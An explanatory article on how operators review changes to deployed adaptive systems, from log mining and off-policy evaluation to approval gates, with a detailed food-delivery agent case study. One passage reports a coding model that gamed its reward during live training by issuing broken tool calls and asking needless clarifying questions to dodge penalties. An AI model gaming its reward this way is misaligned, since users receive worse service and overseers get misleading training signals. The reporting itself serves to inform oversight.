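# Human-approved changes to deployed adaptive systems: log analysis, sandbox trials and impact review before release

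## What is a policy change to an adaptive system, and why hold it for approval?

An adaptive system is a deployed system whose responses depend on the situation and can change based on past interactions. Examples include a tutoring program that picks a pupil's next exercise, a video service's recommender that ranks items for each viewer, and a customer-service agent, which is a language model that follows written instructions and can issue refunds. Each keeps a record of what it did and what happened as a result, so each could in principle learn from every interaction. Many operators instead keep the system fixed while it is in use. They study the records offline, derive a proposed change, test it where it can do no harm, show staff its projected effects, and release it only after someone approves it.

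### Policies and candidate changes

An adaptive system's policy is the rule, prompt, settings or model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) that determine which action the system takes in each situation. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) write a customer-service agent's policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, c)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ visible to the agent and an operating context $c$ made up of procedures, tools and prompt. An operator can therefore change the agent's behaviour by retraining the weights inside $\pi$ or by editing $c$.

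For the tutor, $h_t$ is the pupil's record of answers, an action is an exercise, and the policy may be a single rule that moves the pupil up a level after three correct answers in a row. For the recommender, the history is what the viewer has watched, an action is an ordering of items, and the policy is mostly a trained scoring model. For the customer-service agent, the history is the conversation so far, an action is a reply or a refund, and the policy is the language model and its prompt.

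A candidate change is a proposed change to the policy that is not yet in use. It can be very small. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that trades shares at real prices with simulated money and reviews its own trading rules every night. Its first approved revision corrected a unit. The rules capped position sizes in per cent ("below 12") while the rest of the file used decimals (0.2), so the condition was always true and the cap had no effect.

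A change to a threshold can do more damage than its size suggests. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an agent in a credit pipeline that flags cases for review. Among 4,561 cases that deserved clearance, one proposed threshold removed 287 false flags and added only 4. But it would also have turned 864 of the 6,696 cases that the agent had handled correctly (12.9%) into errors, by clearing owners it should have flagged. Reviewers look only at the flags an agent raises, so they don't see the cases it wrongly clears. A process guided only by visible mistakes will tend to favour such changes.

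Prompt lines and knowledge entries are candidate changes too. In *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support agent for users of a high-performance computing facility, experts correct how the agent handled a question and explain why. Their explanations lead to edits of the agent's diagnostic rules, its stored knowledge and the instructions for the model that grades its answers, but its weights don't change. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), corrections first enter a memory that the system consults when it answers. These changes take effect within hours and are fully reversible. The system's weights change only after enough corrections accumulate to trigger a training step.

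Edits outside a model's weights can be permanent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, compares how long different kinds of self-improvement last. A revised draft lasts only for the task and weights adapted during a session last only for that session, but changes to the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model) accumulate indefinitely.

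### Learning while serving, or frozen between releases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, names the two arrangements in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*. A locked model gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A continual-learning or "adaptive" model has a defined process for changing its behaviour, so the same input may produce a different output after a change. The EU AI Act uses "adaptiveness" for self-learning that changes a system while in use. A tutoring system whose staff rewrite its rules every month therefore shows no adaptiveness under the Act, although it is an adaptive system in the wider sense. The two arrangements differ in speed, exposure to bad feedback, reproducibility and accountability.

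Speed is the case for learning in service. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a ByteDance recommender that sends fresh parameters to the serving machines at intervals of minutes, because users' interests shift that quickly. In a seven-day live comparison on one advertising model, continuous training improved AUC over batch training by between 14.0% and 18.1% a day. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as an ad the user clicked, above a negative one.) Their simulation on a public dataset of ad clicks shows a much smaller gain, and also how the gain depends on the interval:

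| Interval between updates | AUC, continuous training | AUC, batch training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Updating every five hours captures about two thirds of the improvement available from updating every thirty minutes. Five hours is enough time to run automated tests between updates, but hardly enough for a committee to review them. Advertising is also close to the extreme in how quickly its systems need updating, whereas what a pupil needs to know about fractions does not change from hour to hour.

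Human approval takes longer than any entry in that table. When a person had to approve each revision to the AllPath trading agent, Zhang measured a median of 8.8 hours from proposal to decision and a maximum of 80.7 hours, over a weekend. After the operator let the nightly revisions apply automatically, they took about two minutes.

Delaying releases can also make an adaptive system harder to train. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can ship a new version about every five hours. The company wants its training data to come from nearly the same version it is training, because learning from an older version's data is harder and makes it easier to overshoot. In live comparisons, the method raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users'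 code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor uses automated test suites to decide whether to ship a version, and its published process has no human approval step.

The same account describes two ways Composer learned to exploit its reward when trained on live feedback. The training pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed this second problem through monitoring and rewrote the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark, and that each such exploit works as a bug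 report. That is fair, but users have already received worse service by the time an exploit is detected.

Feedback can also be hostile. In 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that learned from its conversations, on Twitter with no check between what users taught it and what it posted. The BBC's *Tay* reported that the chatbot quickly became racist and denied the Holocaust, and that Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours and apologised, while blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Ordinary noise in feedback can also cause harm without an attacker. In *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, the cloud provider AWS warns that a bad automatic update reaches the entire production fleet. It advises validating changes before deployment and not modifying agents at runtime.

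Decisions are easier to reproduce with a frozen system. If a customer complains about a decision made in March, the operator can load the March version and run the case again. Monolith saves a full snapshot once a day. With an update every minute, up to 1,440 versions can serve between two snapshots, and the one that ranked a particular item may be gone. Freezing does not make a language model fully repeatable, because many deployments sample their wording at random. *AskALCF* notes that small prompt changes can interact with that randomness and produce apparent gains that do not replicate. The operator can still run the same case a hundred times on a frozen version to see how much the answers vary.

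Discrete, recorded changes provide accountability. An approved release has a date, defined contents and a person who agreed to it, whereas a Composer update distils billions of tokens of user interaction. Changes can also be made traceable without a gate at release, but the system has to be designed for it. *The Digital Apprentice*, for example, requires every update to trace back to a specific human correction or decision.

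Whether the delay is worth it depends on a few quantities. Suppose a system handles $n$ interactions a day and review takes $d$ days. A good change raises the success rate by $g$, so holding it back forgoes $n d g$ successes. A bad change lowers the rate by $h$ and, without review, stays in service for $t$ days until someone notices, at a cost of $n t h$. If a share $q$ of candidates are bad and reviewers stop a share $r$ of those, the gate pays on average when

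$$q\,r\,t\,h > (1-q)\,d\,g.$$

Suppose, using invented values, that a system handles 10,000 interactions a day, one candidate change in ten is bad, reviewers stop half of the bad ones, $h = 0.03$, $g = 0.01$, review takes one day, and noticing a bad change takes eight. The gate then saves 120 interactions per candidate and forgoes 90. If good monitoring revealed the bad change within one day, the saving would drop to 15, less than the 90 forgone. Eight days is plausible, since the AllPath operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added without approval, at a median lag of eight days, although Zhang cautions that a removal does not prove the rule was wrong.

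The inequality leaves out reviewers' time and the good changes they wrongly reject. More importantly, it treats every failure as equal and repairable. A poor film suggestion is soon forgotten, but an operator cannot easily take back a refund, a share order or an offensive public post. An approval gate is easiest to justify when a change affects actions that are hard to reverse.

### The cycle from log to release

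Suppose the tutor's staff wonder whether pupils could move up after two correct answers instead of three. The change would go through eight steps, with the output of each used in the next.

1. Log. The tutor stores logged interactions: the situation, the action, the outcome and, ideally, the propensity, meaning the probability with which the policy in service chose that action. AWS recommends recording success at the level of the single action, the task and the whole session. For the tutor, the session-level outcome might be whether the pupil can still solve such problems a week later. The records go forward with the version of the policy that produced them.
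2. Find a candidate. Staff or software look for patterns, for instance that pupils with two correct answers nearly always get the third. The output is an exact edit ("three" becomes "two"), the version it applies to and the reason for it.
3. Estimate its effect. Off-policy evaluation uses logs from one policy to estimate how another would perform. If the tutor has been moving a random 5% of pupils up early, the logs contain some evidence. What goes forward is an estimate with its uncertainty and a list of the situations, perhaps the youngest pupils, for which the logs hold too few relevant records.
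4. Try it in a sandbox. The candidate runs in an isolated copy or a simulation, where its actions have no real effect. Staff can aim this trial at the gaps left by the estimate. It yields examples of what the candidate does, including its failures.
5. Report. A projected-impact report combines the estimate and the trial results for the approvers: what the change should do, to whom, and how sure anyone can be.
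6. Approve or refuse. The output is a recorded decision and, if it is positive, the conditions attached to it. These include guardrail metrics, measures that must not worsen beyond a set limit whatever the main measure does. A refusal belongs in the record too, so that nobody rediscovers the same idea next month; the *AskALCF* protocol keeps rejected changes alongside accepted ones.
7. Release in stages. The new rule reaches a small share of pupils first and spreads if the measures hold. If they do not, the operator returns to the previous version, which is a rollback. The output is a set of outcomes under the new policy.
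8. Compare forecast with outcome. Staff set the projection from the report against what happened. The size and direction of the error show how far to trust the next projection, and the new records become the log for the next round.

Hand-overs between steps can fail even when every step works. Somebody may change the live policy while a proposal awaits approval, so the approver agrees to edit a version that is no longer in use. A review during AllPath's construction found this flaw. Approving an old proposal would have silently reversed a newer one that had tightened a safety limit. The agent's software now applies a revision only if the live file is byte-for-byte identical to the file the proposal started from.

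### Three degrees of human involvement

Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements of this cycle by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, software generates and scores the improvements, while people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

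*AskALCF* belongs to the first group because reviewers keep authority over every change that reaches production. Meituan's customer-service system, described in *CARE*, belongs to the second because training runs automatically and a person approves each release. Composer's five-hour updates are close to the third, with engineers watching the results and fixing the reward. AllPath has worked in two of these ways, first with a person approving every nightly revision and later without human approval.

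The kind of change limits how it can be reviewed. A reviewer can read a new line in a prompt and object to it, but can't judge a retrained model by reading the changes to its weights. Reviewers have to judge each retrained model by its measured behaviour instead, so the review depends mostly on the quality of the estimate, the trial and the report.

The same three phrases have another use that is easy to confuse with this one. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) applies them to single actions, so "in the loop" means a person approves each consequential action before it runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such approval gates as common in production systems. Approving one refund affects one customer, while approving a new refund rule affects every customer who meets its conditions until someone changes the rule again. An operator may require one kind of approval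 without the other.

Opinions differ on how long people should stay in the cycle. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) treats human involvement as temporary: people supply much of the judgement early on, then hand each role back to the software once the system's own record is strong enough. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work they surveyed still has a human on the loop, but they surveyed research papers, which are weak evidence of what operators do unpublished. Handing roles back also requires a trustworthy record, and an operator that never compares its forecasts with outcomes doesn't have one, even if it has released many changes without incident.

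## How does an operator get from logs to a proposed change?

An operator has to find interactions in the logs that went badly, work out why, and write a change that addresses the cause. Working out why is the hardest part. A support agent that quotes the wrong refund period may have misread a correct document or relied on an outdated one, and retraining the model would help only if it misread the document.

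### What a log has to hold

A useful record of one decision has six parts. For the tutor that moves pupils up after three correct answers, the record for a pupil with two might look like this:

| Part | Entry for this pupil | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | All answers so far, two correct in a row | Rerunning the decision |
| Action | Stay at this level | Judging the choice |
| Propensity | 0.95, because a random 5% of such pupils move up early | Estimating what another rule would achieve |
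| Policy version | "Three in a row", version 14 | Judging the choice by the rule then in force |
| Outcome | Solves similar problems easily a week later | Telling good choices from bad |
| Later correction | A teacher moves the pupil up by hand | Learning what a person would have done |

The situation should contain all the information available to the system when it acted, and nothing learned later. For the customer-service agent at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, Jiang and colleagues save the exact request sent to the model: the messages so far, the tool descriptions, the written procedures and the generation settings. They keep separate records of what the model produced, what the software stored and what appeared on the customer's screen, because these can differ. In one conversation, the model replied to three messages, but the replies never reached the customer. A reviewer who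 saw only the model's output would have thought they did.

The policy version matters because an action that breaks today's policy may have been correct under an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues judge each failure against the procedures in force when it happened. For a system that queries databases, the version should also cover the layout of the data. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba assistant that answers questions about sports statistics. In six months its operators added three data sources and modified more than 100 fields, so an old query could fail today for reasons unrelated to the model.

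Propensity is easy to leave out of a log. The conversation format that Jiang and colleagues define has no field for it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a support bot on a financial platform whose request log also omits it. That log records how the bot classified each question, which rules matched, how it scored the documents and why it chose its answer. An operator can find failures without propensities, but will usually need them to estimate what a different policy would have achieved. The system has to record the propensity when it acts, because the value depends on the version and settings then in use.

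Outcomes and corrections often arrive days later from another system, and somebody has to match them to the right actions. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of this kind. A team merges two logs in which strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1, and the merge attaches the high score to B. The log contains the same numbers as before, so a check on totals or averages would pass. When Xu and colleagues swapped scores between actions in this way, language models that read the history changed their decisions. Staff who read such a log would probably propose the wrong change too.

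### Finding the failures

A deployed system can get worse even when nobody changes it. The Alibaba assistant at first ran on a mostly fixed configuration, and its weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% over eight weeks. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in users' questions, in the data and in how well the model suited its environment. For example, questions that needed the database made up about 63% of traffic during the playoffs and 43% in the off-season.

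User ratings are the easiest sign of trouble to collect, but they are a poor guide to what needs changing. Most of Keeta's customers never leave a rating, and those who do rate the whole conversation. A customer who gives one star may be angry about cold food. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat a low rating as a reason to suspect a problem in a conversation, but never as proof of a failure.

Handoffs to staff give better information, because a person is about to read the case anyway. On the financial platform, the support worker who takes over sees the customer's question with identifying details masked, the bot's attempted answer, the evidence from business rules and up to 50 help articles that the bot retrieved. The worker marks the article, if any, that would have solved the problem. Wu and colleagues collect labels this way as part of ordinary support work, from people who know the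 subject. But handoffs don't capture customers who accept a wrong answer and leave. Some handoffs are also correct, so counting every handoff as a failure would push the bot to keep cases that a person should handle.

To find quieter failures, the operator has to review conversations that nobody complained about. This is slow even for software: in the two Keeta cases that Jiang and colleagues describe in detail, automated inspection took 26 and 18.5 minutes. A cheaper screening model therefore scores every conversation first, and the full inspection takes a limited number from three groups:

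- conversations with high scores and clear evidence of a fault, where a failure is most likely;
- conversations close to the screening threshold, which show where the screener is unsure;
- low-scoring or rare conversations, so that new kinds of failure can come to light.

If the inspection took only the highest-scoring conversations, it would keep finding the kinds of failure the screener already detects. For each conversation inspected, one model writes an analysis with links to the evidence, and a separate reviewer model challenges it. The outcome is a confirmed failure, expected behaviour, an inconclusive result or a failed review. Only confirmed failures can lead to a change. The inspecting models are not given earlier quality labels or the version of the agent that was serving, because they could learn to classify a conversation as a failure based on its label.

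The resulting failure rate is

$$\widehat{R} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}|}{|\mathcal{Q}|},$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of confirmed failures and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of all conversations, including those that never got a full inspection. Suppose there are 10,000 conversations, of which 600 get the full inspection and 200 turn out to be failures. The rate is 2%, and any failures among the other 9,400 go uncounted. If the confirmed failures are all real, the true rate is therefore at least 2%.

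Automated graders can review more sessions than people can, but someone has to check the graders. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at the Walt Disney Company for diagnosing recommenders on two streaming platforms. Its grader labelled 18,901 of 96,801 sessions (19.5%) as bad on one platform and 4,154 of 101,594 (4.1%) on the other. Kim and colleagues caution against using these figures to compare the platforms, because they wrote and calibrated the grader's instructions separately for each.

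They then asked three other language models to check about 200 verdicts from each platform. At least two of the three agreed with the grader on 96.0% of the verdicts from one platform and 87.6% from the other, but all three agreed on only 80% and 58%. People have not yet checked the verdicts. Wu and colleagues involve people earlier. Their software proposes where an error arose, while human reviewers define the valid labels, inspect borderline cases and approve the marking rules. This gives more reason to trust the labels but limits how many cases the reviewers can cover.

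### Deciding what caused a failure

Attribution means deciding whether a failure came from the model, a rule, a missing document, a tool or the grader. One of the Keeta cases shows why this can be difficult. On 1 August 2026 a customer in Saudi Arabia complained about a charge for an unconfirmed order and named the merchant. The agent looked up and reported on a different merchant's order, delivered three days earlier. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but then displayed a card for the same wrong order. The customer clicked to confirm the card, and the conversation went to a member of staff before anyone had checked the right order.

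The inspection confirmed that this was a failure. But the tool that identifies the customer's current order had returned the old order number three times, and the model had also failed to use the merchant's name, which the customer had clearly stated. If the tool was at fault and the operator retrained the model on this case, the model might learn to work around the broken tool and then make errors once an engineer fixed the tool.

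Another conversation from the same day looked just as bad. A frustrated customer asked about a refund, never got an answer, and saw an order card from the wrong merchant. When the tool returns no order number, as happened here, Keeta's procedure allows the agent only to ask the customer to pick the order. The inspection's first review rejected the analysis, and a second accepted the agent's behaviour as correct. Since the model followed the procedure, an operator who dislikes this outcome should rewrite the procedure.

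Jiang and colleagues sort confirmed failures by cause. Model errors go to training. A wrong or ambiguous procedure goes to whoever maintains it, and a fault in a tool or in the software around the model goes to the engineers. If the grader was mistaken, the operator recalibrates it and discards the label. Timeouts and failed writes are not evidence about quality, so they produce no label.

The attribution step uses controlled replay where it can to tell these causes apart. It reruns the conversation and changes only the model, only the procedure and prompt, or only the tool. If the error disappears when the tool returns the right order, the tool probably caused it. A failure that follows a change to a procedure may have nothing to do with that change, so timing alone is not enough to identify the cause. A case can end with several causes or an "unknown" label. The step still depends on a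 language model's judgement, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how often that judgement is right.

### Matching the fix to the cause

The financial platform's bot works in a fixed sequence, which makes its failures easier to place. It searches a collection of help articles in three ways and merges the results into 50 candidates. A second model, the reranker, puts the most relevant candidates first. Business rules add evidence about the customer's situation, and a language model then chooses to answer from an article, ask a question or hand over to staff. Wu and colleagues match each point of failure to a kind of change:

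| What went wrong | Candidate change |
|---|---|
| The right article was missing or the search did not find it | Write or edit the article, or change how the bot rephrases the question for searching |
| The search found the article but the reranker placed it too low | Retrain the reranker, using the wrong articles it placed higher as counterexamples |
| A rule supplied misleading evidence | Edit the rule or the conditions that trigger it |
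| The evidence was right but the model chose badly | Add the right and wrong choices as a pair for training |
| The bot asked a needless question or failed to ask a needed one | Edit the prompt for clarifying questions or how the bot handles context |
| The bot handed over at the wrong time | Add examples to the handoff policy |

Logs supply the cases that staff examine in review queues. They also supply replay sets, which are recorded cases that a proposed edit must handle before it is adopted. None of these changes happens automatically, and the operator can see why each edit exists and can reverse it.

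Wu and colleagues used the simplest form of this procedure to edit a bot's prompt. They froze 200 recorded conversations and the articles the bot had retrieved, so that only the final prompt could vary. After each edit, they checked which answers had become right and which had become wrong, and a person approved the next small edit. The share of conversations with every turn correct rose from 79.0% to 83.0% after the first edit and 83.5% after the second, and did not change after the third. The conversations came from their development data, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement on new ones.

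Wu and colleagues also used the logs to decide whether to buy a better language model. In a sample of 309 questions, the search found the right article 96.76% of the time, but the reranker put it first only 56.31% of the time. The language model, which read the top 20 candidates, raised that figure to 81.23%. Replacing that model, Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-4o gave 81.88%. They concluded that the reranker was the main problem and retrained it.

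They tested the result on 200 conversations kept out of training. The retrained reranker put the right article first in 79.2% of the relevant turns, up from 69.4%, and the share of fully correct conversations rose from 86.5% to 88.5%, a gain of four conversations. When they kept the old reranker and retrained the language model on 117 pairs of right and wrong choices, the share rose to 90.5%, eight conversations more than the original system. Making both changes raised it to 92.5%.

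The diagnosis was useful but incomplete. GPT-4o was hardly better at the choosing step than the general-purpose model it replaced, but that did not show that the step couldn't be improved. Wu and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically significant, and 200 conversations are too few to rank the two fixes. After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of 1,508 conversations with the new bot correct, compared with 79.00% of 1,508 with the older one. Customers reached the two bots through different entry points, so differences between the customers may explain some of that gap.

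### When a failure has no single wrong turn

A bad set of film recommendations often contains no single mistake, unlike most bad support conversations, because each title may be defensible even though the whole list suits somebody else. AURA therefore looks for patterns across thousands of sessions. Some of its agents (language models with access to data and tools) choose groups of sessions to examine, such as those from children's profiles in one region that received horror promotions. Others sort the bad sessions into categories, study samples from each and suggest a cause. Another agent checks the findings against the sampled sessions.

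The system then compares each finding with the recommender's code and training process and drafts a specific code change. Software checks that the draft refers only to files that exist. A complete run cost $349 on one platform and $253 on the other, with over 90% of that spent on grading individual sessions.

All the agents have read-only access to production data and write code only in an isolated copy of the repository. They can open a request to merge a change, but a named engineer must take responsibility for it before it ships. Engineers can see the sessions behind each finding and dismiss the finding if they disagree. Kim and colleagues treat dismissal as a normal result. They report that engineers trusted findings because the evidence could be checked, and paid less attention to the written explanations.

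That caution was justified, since an early run produced 904 realistic-looking but invented session identifiers. Software now removes any identifier that was not in the input. In a later run, the system found 250 sessions that the original grader had probably misjudged, so some of the "failures" it had set out to explain were grading errors.

An engineer also needs to know that AURA assigns severity labels by how common a problem is. On the first platform, it rated a mismatch with the viewer's preferred genres "critical" because it affected 48.3% of bad sessions, and rated age-inappropriate suggestions, at 2.8%, "medium". On the second platform, it rated age-inappropriate suggestions "low". Kim and colleagues made an exception to keep safety problems in the report however rare they are, but an engineer who worked down the list by severity would still reach them late.

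Genre mismatch was also the largest problem on the second platform, and AURA proposed two fixes for it. One gave the ranking model an explicit measure of how well each title's genre matched the viewer's. The other made the model weigh the viewer's history differently for each title. Kim and colleagues tested both offline on the 1,911 sessions with that problem, and neither improved the ranking. On overall measures, both stayed within 0.1% of the existing recommender. AURA had described a real pattern but had not found a change that helped, which is why Kim and colleagues call its explanations "root-cause hypotheses". The offline test spared the company a live experiment on the two fixes.

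### A complete cycle at a food-delivery service

Keeta's agent handles late, missing and spoiled orders in seven regions. It originally ran on GPT-5.4, which Meituan wanted to replace with its own smaller model, CARE-31B. Jiang and colleagues trained the first version, V0, on logs of the existing service's conversations. They excluded conversations with visible errors and balanced the rest across regions and problems, because one type of problem made up 37.8% of an early sample.

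V0 passed 93.0% of simulated cases, compared with 79.0% for the same model before training. But inspectors confirmed failures in 6.42% of its simulated conversations, compared with 5.59% for the untrained model and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. V0 had learned the company's procedures from another system's conversations, which could not contain V0's own mistakes. Each later version learned from the failures of the version before it.

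The cycle starts with the inspection and attribution described above, which run continuously on live conversations. If the model was at fault, the next step is to cut the conversation at the model's first wrong decision and leave everything before it unchanged. The later turns can't be used for training because they follow from a mistake that a corrected model would not have made. If the earliest error came from a tool, the case goes to the engineers, even if the model also made mistakes later.

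A separate model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then writes the smallest repair that would make the decision acceptable, using only what the agent knew at that moment. For example, if the agent told a customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food when its tool had reported only "not picked up", the repair may remove the unsupported claim. It may not insert the order's real status if that became known only later. An independent verifier checks that the fault was the agent's own, that the repair corrects it, that nothing else has changed and that the new reply follows the procedures in force at the time. The verifier cannot check whether the conversation would have ended well with the repaired reply.

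Training uses two copies of the model. The "student" copy sees the conversation up to the cut and writes its own reply. The "teacher" copy also sees the diagnosis and the repair. As the student writes each token (a word or part of a word), both copies assign probabilities to the possible tokens, and training pulls the student towards the teacher. The loss at position $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \max\Big(\sum_{v \in S_t} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)},\; 0\Big),$$

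where $q_t$ holds the teacher's probabilities, $p_t$ the student's, and $S_t$ the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most likely. Suppose only two tokens matter, one that begins a question and one that begins an unsupported claim. If the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is $0.8 \ln 4 + 0.2 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.83$. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the copies roughly agree and the loss is close to zero, so most of the model's behaviour stays as it was.

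The last version needed only 280 repairs. Jiang and colleagues also tried two common training methods on the same repairs, and both ruined the model. When they trained it to imitate the repaired replies, it began to call tools without stopping. When they trained it to prefer the repaired reply over the faulty one, it immediately handed nearly every customer to staff and passed 15.1% of simulated cases. An approver who saw only this model's confirmed-failure rate, 1.88%, would have had good reason to release it, but the rate was low because the model made few decisions that could be wrong.

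### The simulator and the gates

Each candidate goes through 559 simulated cases. Software generates them from the latest procedures and then freezes them, so that every candidate faces the same test. In one type of case, the system records an order as delivered but the customer never received it. Each part of the simulator holds only some of the facts:

- The simulated customer, a language model, knows that no food has arrived, but not what the delivery record shows.
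- The business simulator holds the record and changes it only when someone takes a valid action.
- The agent has its instructions and whatever its queries return.
- The marking scheme stays hidden until the conversation is over.

If the agent checks the order and reports that it was delivered, the customer objects, and the case then tests how the agent handles the dispute. An agent that guesses the status without checking never reaches the dispute and is scored on its guess. A refund that the agent announces but doesn't issue does not count. The agent passes a case only if it took the required steps, did nothing prohibited and left the order in the right final state.

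Tone and language play no part in that result, so the inspection procedure then goes through the simulated conversations to look for other faults. The two results form a combined score,

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Acc} + (100 - \widehat{R})\big],$$

where Acc is the percentage of cases passed and $\widehat{R}$ the percentage of conversations with a confirmed failure. A candidate goes forward if its score is at least as high as that of the version in service. It then serves some of the live traffic alongside GPT-5.4, and Jiang and colleagues compare customer ratings for the two. Finally, a person approves the release, and the previous version stays available for rollback.

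Averaging the two measures lets a gain on one offset a loss on the other. From V4 to V5, confirmed failures fell from 23 to 11, but six fewer simulated cases passed. V5 would have failed a guardrail metric that allowed no drop in cases passed. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on what the six cases were, because a wrong refund harms a customer more than a clumsy sentence does, but the formula gives both the same weight.

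### Results over five iterations

V0 began serving on 30 July 2026 and V5 on 5 October, so an iteration took about 13 days on average. The last column of the table below gives each version's percentage of four- and five-star ratings minus GPT-5.4's percentage over the same period.

| Version | Simulated cases passed (%) | Confirmed failures (%) | Combined score | Live satisfaction against GPT-5.4 (points) |
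|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80 | 4.60 | 96.10 | – |
| V0 | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

V5 has fewer than half as many confirmed failures as GPT-5.4, but it also passes fewer simulated cases. It scores higher on customer satisfaction in live use, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.47$), so Jiang and colleagues claim only that customers are about equally satisfied with the two. That is still a good result for Meituan, because V5's median reply time is 27.7% shorter and replacing GPT-5.4 completely would lower the cost per service order by 70.5%, not counting research, storage and extra staff.

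V1's confirmed failures fell by about a third from V0, but its live satisfaction gap nearly doubled. Ratings were scarce in the early periods, so the wider gap may be noise. Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the offline gate but no threshold for the live comparison, so it is unclear what live result would have stopped V1. They also changed the software around the model between versions. GPT-5.4 received those changes at the same time, so they don't distort the comparison within a period, but they make it harder to attribute the trend across versions to training alone.

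The fall from 6.42% to 1.97% needs the most careful interpretation. The operator is reporting on its own system, and the figure comes from simulated conversations. An outside frontier model does the inspection, attribution and repairs, because a model that diagnosed its own failures might reinforce its own errors. But the same inspection procedure both selects failures for training and measures the improvement. Jiang and colleagues keep training cases out of the test and hide each version's identity from the inspecting models, which prevents the most obvious forms of cheating. CARE-31B may still have learned to avoid what this procedure flags, including things that customers don't mind. The customers' ratings don't have this problem, but they support a smaller claim.

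Jiang and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They have not measured how closely the simulator resembles real customers, or yet reported how the inspection compares with human judgement across languages. Each candidate is tested only on the latest procedures, so the test might miss one that has become worse at following older procedures. They also do not report what the person who approves a release sees, or whether anyone has ever refused one.

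### Privacy when mining conversations

Support conversations contain names, addresses, orders and complaints, and every step described here copies them somewhere new. Jiang and colleagues require authorisation for collecting conversations, remove identifying details, limit who can see the records and log each access. They also keep customer identifiers and credentials out of prompts and reports. Keeping them out of prompts helps with replay, because deleting a name from a saved request would leave the operator without the exact input the model received.

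Using an outside model for inspection also exposes customer conversations to another company. Meituan replaced GPT-5.4 partly because it had limited control over where its data went. It now runs CARE-31B in-house to answer customers, but still sends the conversations it inspects to another company's frontier model. An operator whose contracts or data-protection duties rule that out would need an in-house inspector that is independent of the model it inspects.

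## How can old logs show what an untried policy would do?

Forecasting a candidate change's effect from the past outcomes of the actions it favours can give a badly wrong answer, because the policy in service determined which customers got which action. Off-policy evaluation corrects for this using propensities, the probabilities of choosing each action, which the system recorded when it made each choice.

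### Why logged averages mislead

Suppose a food-delivery agent answers complaints about late orders with either a voucher or an apology. It offers a voucher to 80% of angry customers and 10% of calm ones, choosing at random within each group. An invented log of 1,000 complaints looks like this:

| Customers | Vouchers | Resolved | Apologies | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 320 | 160 (50%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
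| Calm | 60 | 54 (90%) | 540 | 432 (80%) |
| All | 380 | 214 (56.3%) | 620 | 464 (74.8%) |

In the bottom row, the apology's resolution rate is 18.5 points higher than the voucher's, yet within each group the voucher did 10 points better. The voucher's overall rate is low because 84% of the vouchers went to angry customers, who are hard to satisfy whatever they receive, while 87% of the apologies went to calm ones. Mood is a confounder because it influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome. An operator who trusted the bottom row and stopped giving vouchers would see the share of resolved complaints fall from 67.8% to about 64%.

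With only two groups and two actions, staff can use a table to compare the actions within each group. In practice, each situation is a whole conversation or viewing history, and hardly any two are the same, so operators need a correction they can apply to each record.

### Reweighting the log

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy in service, $\pi$ the candidate, $x$ the situation, $a$ the action and $r$ the outcome (1 for a resolved complaint, 0 otherwise). The operator wants to know the candidate's value, which is its average outcome over all situations:

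$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \Pr(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \bar r(x,a),$$

where $\bar r(x,a)$ is the average outcome of action $a$ in situation $x$. The log contains actions in the proportions that $\pi_0$ chose them. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects the proportions by giving each record a weight and averaging the weighted outcomes:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i.$$

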